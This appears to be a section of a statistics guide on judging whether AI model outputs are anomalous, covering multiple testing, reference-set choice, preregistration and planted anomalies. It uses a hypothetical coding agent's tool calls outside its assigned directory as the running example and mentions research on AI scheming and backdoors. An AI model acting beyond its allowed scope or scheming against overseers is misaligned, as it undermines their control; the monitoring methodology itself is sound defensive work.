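A rank p-value limits false alarms only if the analyst picks the case and the reference set without looking at the scores. People often notice a case because its score is high, or choose a reference set after seeing whether it makes the case look anomalous. The p-value can then mislead even if it is correct for that case and that set.

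### Rare anomalies among many normal outputs

Suppose an analyst screens 10,000 outputs, 10 of them anomalous, using a detector with a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The detector will flag about 8 of the anomalies and about 100 of the 9,990 normal outputs. Its precision (the share of flags that are correct) is therefore 8 out of roughly 108, or 7.4%.

Precision depends on the prevalence π, the share of all outputs that are anomalous:

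precision = (π × true-positive rate) / (π × true-positive rate + (1 − π) × false-positive rate)

| Prevalence | Precision of the same detector |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99% |
| 10% | 90% |
| 1% | 45% |
| 0.1% | 7.4% |

Researchers often test detectors on equal numbers of normal and anomalous cases, as in the first row. Expecting the same precision when anomalies are rare is a form of the base-rate fallacy. *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?* (2026) gives an extreme example, in which a classifier searches 100 billion web documents for 10,000 in a rare language. It finds 9,900 of them, but its false-positive rate of 0.01% produces 10 million false flags.

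AUROC does not reveal this problem, because it compares one random anomalous case with one random normal one and so does not depend on prevalence. If normal and anomalous scores both follow normal distributions with the same spread, the detector in the table has an AUROC of about 0.99 at every prevalence. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) therefore rejects the common complaint that AUROC is too optimistic when anomalies are rare. The mistake is to read AUROC as a forecast of how many flags will be right. Some people switch to the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which does depend on prevalence. But *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), which concerns software for spotting early signs of cancer in the oesophagus, points out that neither measure shows how much work the false alarms will cause.

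It is better to ask for the true-positive and false-positive rates at the threshold people will actually use, with an interval for each, and the precision at a realistic prevalence. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial moderation service, reports deliberately pessimistic precision at assumed prevalences of 1%, 5% and 10%, using the lower limit of the true-positive rate and the upper limit of the false-positive rate. If the analyst's false-positive rate of 1% came from one false flag among 100 normal cases, its 95% interval extends to about 5.4%. At that rate the detector would raise about 540 false flags, and its precision would be 1.4%.

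The prevalence is usually a guess. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of systems that try to predict unethical actions by AI models, assumes 8%. It bases this figure on the rate of malicious user requests and acknowledges that models may misbehave at a different rate.

A detector with low precision can still be useful. An analyst who reads the 108 flagged outputs instead of all 10,000 finds 8 of the 10 anomalies. The analyst can also raise the threshold until the false-positive rate is 0.01%. With the same normal distributions, the detector would then flag about three anomalies and one normal output, but it would miss the other seven anomalies.

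### The most extreme of many outputs

Even if all 1,000 outputs in a batch are normal, the highest-scoring one will typically look like a 1-in-1,000 event when compared with a large reference set. The chance that at least one of 1,000 independent normal outputs has a p-value of 0.001 or lower is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Physicists call this the look-elsewhere effect. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (Araz and Spannowsky, 2026) gives the example of a search for new particles that tests 200 regions of the data at the 5% level. If there is nothing to find, about ten regions will still look promising.

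The coding agent's 9 outside calls had a p-value of 0.007 compared with its other tasks. If the analyst noticed that run because it was the most extreme of 200, the p-value is weak evidence, since at least one of 200 normal runs would have a p-value that low about 75% of the time. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the p-value by the number of outputs searched. Here that gives 1.4, which we cap at 1.

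The correction requires knowing how many outputs someone looked through, and often nobody kept count. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at AISI, 2025) describes how the same problem misled researchers who taught sign language to apes in the 1960s and 1970s. They wrote down the most impressive signs, such as a chimp signing "water bird" on seeing a swan, without asking how often such combinations would occur by chance. Enthusiasm faded after the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded and analysed every interaction with his own chimp. Summerfield and colleagues see a similar reliance on anecdotes in research on whether AI models scheme against their developers.

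An analyst who scores a case at every layer of a model and reports only the layer where it stands out will also get false alarms. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a 2009 study in which researchers showed a dead salmon photographs of people and found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. They had tested many spots without correcting for the number. The paper deliberately repeats the mistake with BERT, a language model, after setting its weights at random. Some of the model's activations still correlated with whether film reviews were positive, at p < 0.05.

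### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false alarm, which is stricter than most screening requires. A team that reads every flagged output can tolerate some normal ones. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the false-discovery rate, which is the average share of flagged cases that are normal. (The share counts as zero when there are no flags.) For m cases and a target rate q:

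1. Calculate a p-value for every case.
2. Sort the p-values from lowest to highest.
3. Compare the lowest with q/m, the second lowest with 2q/m, and in general the kth lowest with kq/m.
4. Find the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most kq/m.
5. Flag the k cases with the lowest p-values. If no p-value meets its limit, flag nothing.

Suppose there are ten cases, q is 10%, the five lowest p-values are 0.002, 0.012, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.048, and the rest are all above 0.1. The limits for the lowest five are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The analyst flags all five cases, even though the fourth p-value is above its limit, because the fifth is below its limit. The Bonferroni correction at the same level would flag only the first.

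The original proof assumes that the p-values are independent, but they are not when the analyst ranks every case against the same reference set. If the set happens to contain few high scores, all the cases get lower p-values. Bates and colleagues proved that the procedure still works for conformal p-values, which are rank p-values from comparisons that the analyst did not use to fit the detector. Sharing a reference set makes these p-values tend to rise and fall together, a kind of dependence that does not push the false-discovery rate above q. Their proof requires the normal test cases to be independent of each other and of the reference data.

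Mary and Roquain (2021), in *Semi-supervised multiple testing*, obtain the same limit under a weaker condition, which is roughly that the normal test cases and the comparisons are exchangeable. They also describe the procedure in a way that makes it easier to understand. For any threshold, let K be the number of test cases above it and V the number of the n comparisons above it. Then

estimated share of false flags = (V + 1)/(n + 1) × m/K

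The first factor estimates the false-positive rate. Multiplying it by m gives the number of false flags to expect if nearly all cases are normal, and dividing by K gives their share of the flagged cases. The procedure uses the lowest threshold at which this estimated share is at most q. One of their illustrations has 17 comparisons, 14 test cases and a q of 20%. Twelve test cases and 2 comparisons score above the chosen threshold, so the estimated share is 3/18 × 14/12, or 19.4%, and the procedure flags all 12 test cases.

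The guarantee applies to the average share of false flags across reference sets and batches. In one run of a simulation by Araz and Spannowsky, 10 of 200 regions contained a signal. With a target of 10%, the procedure flagged all 10 and 2 others, so 17% of its flags were false, but the average over 2,000 repetitions stayed below the target. If a batch contains no anomalies, every flag is false, and a target of 10% means that up to one such batch in ten will produce flags.

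Other methods can fail when test cases share a reference set. Fisher's combination test merges many p-values to test whether a batch contains any anomalies. Bates and colleagues show that a version meant to give false alarms 5% of the time gives them 20.5% of the time when there are many comparison cases and three times as many test cases.

### How many comparisons screening takes

The procedure needs far more comparisons than a single test does. The estimated share of false flags is lowest when no comparison scores above the threshold, so V is 0. To flag K cases, the analyst therefore needs at least

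n = m/(q × K) − 1

With 10,000 outputs and a target of 10%, flagging a single output takes at least 99,999 comparisons. Flagging ten together takes at least 9,999, and with that many, all ten must outscore every comparison. With 999 comparisons, the procedure cannot flag fewer than 100 outputs. Suppose only 10 outputs are anomalous. Even if all 10 outscore the 999 comparisons, only about 10 normal outputs will do so by luck. The total of about 20 is far short of 100, so the procedure will almost certainly flag nothing.

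Mary and Roquain suggest, as a rule of thumb, that n should be about m/(q × k), where k is the number of anomalies the score could detect if the analyst knew the exact distribution of normal scores. They applied the procedure to a search for faint galaxies with about 3.3 million test cases and as many comparisons. But when a large share of the cases are detectable anomalies, 5 or 10 comparisons can be enough.

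The analyst can't avoid the problem by keeping only the 100 highest scores and setting m to 100, because all 10,000 outputs were part of the search. Randomising the p-values helps only a little. With 999 comparisons, a case that outscores them all would get a random p-value between 0 and 0.001 instead of exactly 0.001. Deng and Fu (2026), in *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets*, prove that this keeps the false-discovery rate under control if the random draws are independent of the scores. Giving the lowest draws to the highest scores breaks that guarantee. Randomising can produce discoveries that were otherwise impossible, but it is not generally a substitute for a larger reference set.

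Weighting the comparisons makes the shortage worse. When the analyst adjusted the spring tasks to match the autumn workload, an installation task had a weight of 10, so its lowest possible p-value was 10/(10 + 999), or about 0.01 instead of 0.001. *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (2026) warns that with such weights even an arbitrarily extreme score may fail to pass the threshold. The proof for shared reference sets doesn't automatically cover weighted p-values. For these, Araz and Spannowsky recommend the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which divides q by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m. For 10,000 outputs the sum is about 9.8, so the analyst needs roughly ten times as many comparisons.

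None of these corrections helps if the reference set isn't comparable with the cases. In Araz and Spannowsky's test on simulated particle collisions, background events in the comparison region scored differently from those in the region under test. This difference alone produced an apparent signal of about 46 standard deviations, which no plausible correction for the number of searches would remove.

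### Trying several reference sets

The analyst can also raise false alarms by testing one case against several reference sets and reporting the most striking result. With four independent tests at the 5% level, the chance that at least one flags a normal case is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%.

The tests are rarely independent, because they all use the same case and the sets often overlap. This lowers the chance of a false alarm by an amount that depends on the overlap. For example, if each test gives a normally distributed z-score and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the chance is about 14%. At a correlation of 0.9 it is about 9%, and if the four sets are identical it is 5%.

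Each choice can look reasonable by itself. *Calibrated Order-Randomized Rosenblatt Tests* (Pournaderi, 2026) gives the example of two measurements that normally have a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. In one observation, the first is 2 and the second is 0. If we predict the second from the first, we expect 1.8, so the second is 4.1 standard deviations too low. If we predict the first from the second, we expect 0, so the first is 4.6 standard deviations too high. A test that flags only low values will therefore raise an alarm only when we predict the second from the first.

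An analyst can use the same freedom to make a worrying case look normal. Suppose the 9 outside calls had come from a task that needed no software installed, and their rank p-value among such tasks was 0.002. Adding the 39 installation tasks "to have more data" raises the p-value to 0.007. If the analyst then adds 200 tasks that rebuild whole systems, 60 of which scored 9 or more, the p-value rises to 67/1,200, or 0.056, which is above the usual 5% threshold even though the agent's behaviour has not changed.

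### Correcting for every set tried

The Bonferroni correction works for reference sets too, however much they overlap. The analyst multiplies the lowest p-value by the number of sets tried, including any abandoned along the way. The agent's 9 calls had p-values of 0.007, 0.15, 0.60 and 0.20 against four sets, so the corrected p-value is 4 × 0.007 = 0.028. Pournaderi lists another valid method, doubling the average p-value, which gives 0.48.

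The results differ so much because one very low p-value is enough to make the Bonferroni result low, while the average is low only if most of the p-values are. An analyst who chooses between the two after seeing the results is selecting again. If the rule is to raise an alarm only when every set gives a low p-value, the analyst can use the highest p-value, here 0.60, without correction.

With four sets and an overall level of 5%, the Bonferroni correction requires a p-value of 0.0125 or less, which takes at least 79 comparisons in a set. The sets of four other models and 19 reruns were too small to reach that threshold.

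The correction guards only against false alarms. Someone who wants to dismiss the case can keep adding irrelevant sets to the list, and once it has eight sets, the 0.007 becomes 0.056. The list therefore has to be final before anyone sees the results.

### Writing the rule beforehand

The safest approach is to write down the score, the reference set, the threshold and how cases will be chosen before looking at any scores. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) offers a template. Researchers also state how many prompt versions they tried and which models they used during development. If a language model will grade the outputs, they commit to its version and instructions.

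A written rule makes it harder to move the threshold later. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) describes a study of financial market prices in which the researchers had decided beforehand to claim a fast effect only if a certain measure reached 0.30. The measure came out at 0.068, and they dropped the claim. They admit that they were tempted to relax the threshold.

An analyst who looks only for anomalies specified in advance will miss the ones that nobody thought of, and those may matter most. Analysts usually address this by splitting the data. On one part, they can try any score and any reference set, because the result is only a hypothesis. They then settle on one test and run it on the rest of the data, which they have not used in the search.

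Suppose the analyst notices while exploring that the agent seems to leave its directory when a task description mentions shared tools. To test this, the analyst could collect 20 new tasks that mention shared tools and run each one with and without that phrase. Before the runs, the analyst could decide to count the pattern as confirmed only if the agent makes more outside calls with the phrase in at least 15 of the 20 pairs. If the phrase made no difference, this would happen at most 2.1% of the time.

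Rerunning the original task would not be enough. The 19 reruns showed that the 9 calls were not a fluke, but the analyst had picked that task from many, and some task has to have the highest average. *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025) makes the general point that confirmation needs its own design and is not simply a repeat of the exploratory study. An analyst who splits existing data should also keep all runs of a task on the same side of the split, or the confirmation will reuse tasks that suggested the hypothesis.

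Fresh runs may also reduce the number of comparisons needed for screening. If the analyst reruns only the inputs that produced the 108 flagged outputs, flagging eight of them together at a 10% false-discovery rate takes at least 134 comparisons, compared with 12,499 for the full batch. This works if the normal outputs among the 108 scored highly by chance. If some normal inputs always produce high scores, the comparisons must also be normal inputs that the detector flagged. At a false-positive rate of 1%, finding 134 of those means screening about 13,400 normal inputs, so rerunning no longer saves any work.

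Confirmation data can be used only once. *Before the Choice* (2026), a study of language models' internal representations, fixed its thresholds and then ran its main test once, on 293 pairs of examples. The test failed, and the study let the result stand. Later exploration of other data suggested a new pattern, which the paper describes as a hypothesis that still needs a fresh test.

Language models create a further difficulty, because anyone can run a released model in private before registering a plan. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose registering the analysis and then running it on the first suitable model released afterwards. They tested 11 model set-ups on two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, models had to identify AI-written peer reviews in a collection from 2020, before such tools were widely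 available. When a set-up produced a false result on one model, it did not produce one on the next model in 73.9% of cases on this task and 72.7% on the other. In a test they had registered in advance, 6 of 7 false results disappeared.

The method suits an analyst who uses a language model as a grader and may have adjusted the grader's instructions until a case looked anomalous. It cannot confirm a suspicion about one particular model, because a newer model may behave differently for good reasons. About a quarter of the false results also remained after the change of model.

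Sometimes no fresh data are available, for instance because the company has withdrawn the model or repeating the behaviour would be dangerous. The finding then remains exploratory, but people may still have to act on it. Summerfield and colleagues accept that releasing preliminary findings can be useful. If an agent has attacked a real network, the developer should restrict its access at once, even if no one can show that the attack was statistically unusual.

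## Testing the reference set and reporting the verdict

Correcting for the number of searches doesn't help if the reference set isn't comparable with the case. The analyst can test comparability with four checks before relying on the set. The checks work best in the order below, because a set that fails an early check can give misleading results in later ones.

### Ranking fresh normal cases

The analyst collects new cases of the same kind as the suspicious one, confirms that they are normal and ranks each against the reference set. These cases must not have been used to choose the set or fit the score. If the set is comparable, the rank p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, with about 10% of them at or below 0.1 and half at or below 0.5.

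Suppose 5 of 40 fresh installation tasks make at least 9 outside calls. When we rank them against all 999 other tasks, each of the five has a p-value of 0.007 or lower. If the installation tasks were comparable to the 999, we would expect about 0.3 p-values that low among the 40, so the 999 tasks are the wrong set for judging an installation task. When we rank the five against the 39 installation tasks instead, they have p-values of 0.15 or lower. We would expect about six that low, so this check shows no problem with using the 39 tasks.

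If the p-values of fresh normal cases aren't uniform, their distribution shows what is wrong with the reference set. Too many low p-values mean that the comparisons score lower than normal cases do, so the set will cause false alarms. Too many high p-values mean that the comparisons score higher than normal cases do, perhaps because the set is contaminated, so anomalies will be missed. If the p-values pile up at both ends, the fresh cases vary more than the comparisons. When most runs make no outside calls, their tied scores cause a harmless pile-up near 1, which can be removed by breaking ties at random.

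The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test makes this check formal. For every possible score, it compares the share of fresh cases at or below that score with the share of comparisons, and it takes the largest gap. With N fresh cases and n comparisons, a gap is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds roughly

1.36 × √((n + N)/(n × N))

With 40 fresh cases and 39 comparisons, the limit is 0.31, so the test would detect only a large mismatch. With 200 of each, the limit is 0.14. The test is also insensitive to differences among the highest scores, so the analyst should separately count how many fresh cases the planned threshold would flag.

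A reference set can fail testing even when its construction makes it look comparable. In *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) study tests for whether a model trained on part of a benchmark. They split collections of text at random, trained models on one half and checked how often their test wrongly flagged text from the other half. The false-alarm rate should have been at most 5%, but it was 28.5% and 57.2% in two of the six set-ups, which they excluded from their main analysis.

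### A classifier that never sees the model

Next, the analyst checks whether the flagged and reference inputs differ by training a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart using only the inputs, then testing it on held-out inputs. If its AUROC is well above 0.5, the flagged cases' high scores may be due to the inputs rather than to anything unusual in the model.

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) made this warning prominent in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*. They examined eight datasets that researchers had used to test membership inference. On all eight, simple methods with no access to any model distinguished training documents from other documents better than the best published attack. The table shows the share of training documents correctly identified in four of these datasets.

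| Dataset | False-positive rate | Best published attack | Inputs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA (Wikipedia pages) | 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Project Gutenberg books | 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| LAION-MI (image captions) | 1% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| arXiv papers from adjacent months | 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |

WikiMIA takes its training documents from before 2017 and its non-training documents from 2023 onwards. A search for dates in the text alone identified 52.3% of the training documents, and a classifier that counts words identified 94.7%. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, also traced the apparent success of some attacks to differences in date.

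Das and colleagues found the problem even where researchers had tried to prevent it. The Gutenberg dataset contains only books published between 1850 and 1910, but the website had changed the format of its prefaces between the two collections, for instance by replacing ".htm" with ".html" in links. In LAION-MI, the two groups of captions were matched so that they were hard to tell apart on average. But the captions from outside the training data had gone through translation software, which never produces certain characters. Each of those characters appears in fewer than 1% of the training captions, but that is enough to identify a few training captions with great confidence.

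These results show that we could not tell from the datasets whether the attacks worked. They don't prove that the attacks got no information from the models, and for the arXiv papers the margin is tiny.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a cleaner comparison, *CheckMIABench*, using the fact that developers shuffle training data. The documents a model saw before a given checkpoint therefore come from the same distribution as those it was due to see afterwards. Input-only classifiers trained on 4,000 examples of each kind had AUROCs between 0.490 and 0.505. On the same data, none of six published attacks did significantly better than chance on Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. The older problem persists elsewhere, and *FiMMIA* (2025) reports severe differences in most of the recent text and image benchmarks it examines.

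Wang and colleagues also explain how cleaning can create a difference between the training and held-out data. Suppose a rare document exists in two copies. If both are in the training data, removing duplicates there leaves one. If both are in the held-out data, and the researchers remove only held-out documents that match the training data, both survive. In earlier work, a word-counting classifier reached an AUROC of 0.86 on some datasets cleaned this way. An analyst should therefore apply every filter to the cases and the comparisons in the same way.

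The analyst also has to decide how close to 0.5 the AUROC must be to accept a set. Shihab and colleagues at first accepted a set if the 95% interval for the AUROC contained 0.5 or the estimate was at most 0.55. That rule makes a set easier to accept when the test is small, because small tests give wide intervals that nearly always contain 0.5. Their later rule is better because it requires the upper end of the interval to be at most 0.55.

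Failing this check disqualifies the set in membership inference, because the question there is what the model trained on. It doesn't necessarily do so when the analyst suspects a backdoor. The trigger is part of the input, so a classifier that separates the groups may have found it, and the analyst should look at which words the classifier relies on. For the coding agent, only six of the 999 comparison tasks reached 9 calls, which is too few to train a classifier, but reading their descriptions is enough to see that five need software installed.

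If better inputs aren't available, the analyst can repeat the whole comparison on a model that cannot have the suspected property. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) does this with a model trained on entirely different data, and counts only the accuracy above what that model gives. The analyst can also apply a statistical correction. In simulations from *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026), a difference between the groups made an attack look stronger than it was, and the correction removed the excess.

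### Planted anomalies

A comparable set may still be too small or too noisy to reveal an anomaly. Shihab and colleagues point out that a test can find no evidence either because nothing is wrong or because it has little power. To tell these cases apart, the analyst can create anomalies of increasing strength and see which ones the procedure flags.

Suppose the five highest scores among the 39 installation tasks are 9, 9, 10, 11 and 12. At a threshold of 0.05, the analyst can flag only runs with 12 or more outside calls. If a run would normally make 5, misbehaviour has to add at least 7 for the procedure to flag it. The analyst can confirm this by instructing the agent to open 2, 4, 8 or 16 extra files outside its directory. If the true-positive rate doesn't rise with the number of files, something is wrong with the score or the way the analyst computes it. If the procedure flags only the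 runs with 16, an unflagged run could still involve a good deal of misbehaviour.

An anomaly can grow stronger faster than it becomes easier to detect. When Banaei and colleagues inserted arXiv papers into the training data up to 32 times, the average effect on a paper's log-probability grew almost in proportion to the number of copies, but the effect also varied more between papers. Going from one copy to eight multiplied the average effect by about 7, while the effect divided by its standard deviation rose only from 0.61 to 2.21.

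Measuring power this way is safer than calculating it from a formula. Shihab and colleagues used a normal approximation to predict how many benchmark questions would give 80% power. In all nine set-ups that passed their input-only check, the real power was lower, between 1% and 74%. They then simulated the actual test on scores they had already collected. The resulting sample sizes had between 78.5% and 92% power in eight set-ups, and the method gave no recommended size for the ninth.

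Planted anomalies may be easier to find than natural ones. Shihab and colleagues trained a small model on reading-test questions in four forms, using four copies of each, and compared it with a model trained the same way without them. The standardised effect was 1.01 for exact copies, 0.70 for paraphrases, 0.44 for questions with the words shuffled and −0.01 for the answers alone. The forms differed in how much text they added, so the order is only suggestive. Still, an analyst who had planted only exact copies would have overestimated how well the test detects the other forms.

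An anomaly's strength does not fully predict whether it will be detected either. Johnston and colleagues measured how much a model's behaviour changed when they switched a prompt from Alice to Bob. Larger changes were usually easier to detect, but detection was poor on one dataset with a large change and good on another with a small one. They warn that their manipulations are artificial and that the detectors might do no better than chance on real tasks. The analyst should therefore plant several kinds of anomaly, including some designed to be hard to notice, and treat the resulting detection rates as optimistic.

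### Trying every defensible set

Usually more than one reference set is reasonable. The analyst can judge the case against each of them and publish all the results, which social scientists call a multiverse analysis. A set is defensible if the analyst could have justified it before seeing any scores and it has passed the earlier checks. The 999 mixed tasks don't qualify for judging an installation task, because the fresh cases ranked too high among them. Suppose these five sets do:

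| Reference set | Tasks | Scoring 9 or more | Rank p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All installation tasks | 39 | 5 | 0.15 |
| Those needing more than one package | 21 | 4 | 0.23 |
| One installation task per project | 24 | 3 | 0.16 |
| Installation tasks, including earlier months | 85 | 9 | 0.12 |
| The 50 tasks nearest in context | 50 | 5 | 0.12 |

The verdict is the same in every row, so it doesn't depend on one arbitrary choice. The rows aren't five independent pieces of evidence, though, because the sets overlap heavily. If one row had a p-value of 0.01, the analyst would need to find out which choice caused the change and report that the verdict depends on it. Reporting that row as the main result would require the correction for the number of sets tried.

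Averaging over randomly drawn sets is another way to depend less on any one of them. In SetAD, Gao and colleagues train a model to estimate how many anomalies a small group of data points contains. To judge a case x, they place it in a group C with seven randomly drawn points, most of them normal, and calculate the group's score φ. They then subtract the average score that the group gets when other points from the same pool take the case's place:

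score(x) = average over groups C of [φ(C with x) − average of φ(C with another point)]

They found that performance improved steadily between 10 and 80 groups, and they use 60. The subtraction raised the average AUPRC on ten datasets slightly, from 0.694 to 0.701. The version without it also averaged over groups, so these figures do not measure the benefit of averaging. The datasets were tables of measurements, and nobody knows whether the method would work as well on language model behaviour.

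Averaging over many reference sets reduces random sampling error, but it doesn't remove a bias that all the sets share. Suppose the pool contains only tasks that need no installation, on which the agent averages 2.9 outside calls with a standard deviation of 2. Normal installation tasks average 5.4, so they will look 2.5 calls too high. The mean of seven randomly drawn tasks has a standard error of about 0.8, and averaging over 60 such groups reduces this to about 0.1, but the 2.5-call bias remains. Subtracting the scores of other tasks in the pool doesn't remove it either, because none of those tasks needs installation.

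### When a reference set expires

The analyst should decide when a reference set will expire while building it. A sensible rule is to retire the set when the developer changes the model, its tools or its instructions, when users start sending different kinds of work, or after a fixed period such as three months. The fixed period is necessary because a company can change what runs under a model's name without telling anyone, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found.

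To detect changes in the model or its tools, the analyst can store some of the reference tasks and rerun them every month in the same environment. Because the inputs are the same, they can't be the cause of a shift in the scores. Shihab and colleagues similarly compare training runs and accept a Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap of less than 0.15. With too few scores, chance alone can produce a gap that large. Two independent groups of 100 scores from the same distribution will differ by at least 0.15 about one time in five, but two groups of 200 will do so only about one time in fifty. Comparing each task's old and new scores can detect smaller changes.

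To detect a change in what users ask for, the analyst can train a classifier to distinguish this month's inputs from those in the reference set, using only the inputs. Rerunning stored tasks can't reveal such a change. If only the mix of familiar tasks has changed, weighting the old comparisons to match the new mix may be enough. Otherwise the analyst needs new comparisons.

A monthly test will also raise false alarms. Over a year with no real change, the chance of at least one is 46% at the 5% significance level and 11% at the 1% level. The analyst can use the stricter level, or check each alarm with a second round of runs before discarding the set.

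### The verdict on the 9 tool calls

The analyst can now state a verdict on the coding agent:

> On this task, the agent made 9 tool calls outside its assigned directory. This is usual for this agent on this task, since 11 of 19 reruns made at least 9. We have not shown it to be unusual among the agent's tasks that need software installed, where 5 of 39 had at least 9 (rank p-value 0.15, and between 0.12 and 0.23 with four other reference sets). We cannot say whether it is unusual compared with other models, because we tested only four. Whether the agent was allowed to make these calls is a separate question that depends on its instructions.

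The analyst needs more models to settle the cross-model comparison. Further runs of the same four would still help, since each has attempted the task only once. If one of them reached 9 calls in half its runs, the agent would no longer stand out. But if none ever did, the analyst would have shown only that the agent differs from those four. With only four models, the lowest possible rank p-value would still be 1/5, however many times each ran. Shihab and colleagues count repeated outputs for one benchmark question as a single observation for the same reason.

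To reach a p-value of 0.05, the analyst needs at least 19 other models, from families that are as independent as possible. Each model should attempt this task several times with the same tools, instructions and limits. The analyst then ranks the agent's average over its reruns, again excluding the original run, among the other models' averages.

There may not be 19 sufficiently independent families. With nine, the lowest possible p-value is 0.10, so the analyst would have to accept 0.10 as the threshold before the runs or leave the question open.

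### What to report

A reader needs the following to check or challenge a verdict:

- The case, including the input, the exact version of the model, the date and how the case came to the analyst's attention.
- The score, with enough detail for someone else to compute it, and whether the analyst chose it before or after seeing the case.
- The rule for including comparisons, the results of the checks and the date on which the set expires.
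- The size of the set and the unit it counts. For example, 1,000 runs of 40 tasks count as 40 tasks.
- Who certified that the comparisons were normal, and how. If nobody did, the report should call their normality an assumption.
- Every reference set tried, including abandoned ones, with its result.
- The claim in relational form, which names the score and the reference set. "Nine outside calls is not unusual for this agent among its installation tasks" is a claim that someone can test, while "the agent behaved normally" is not.
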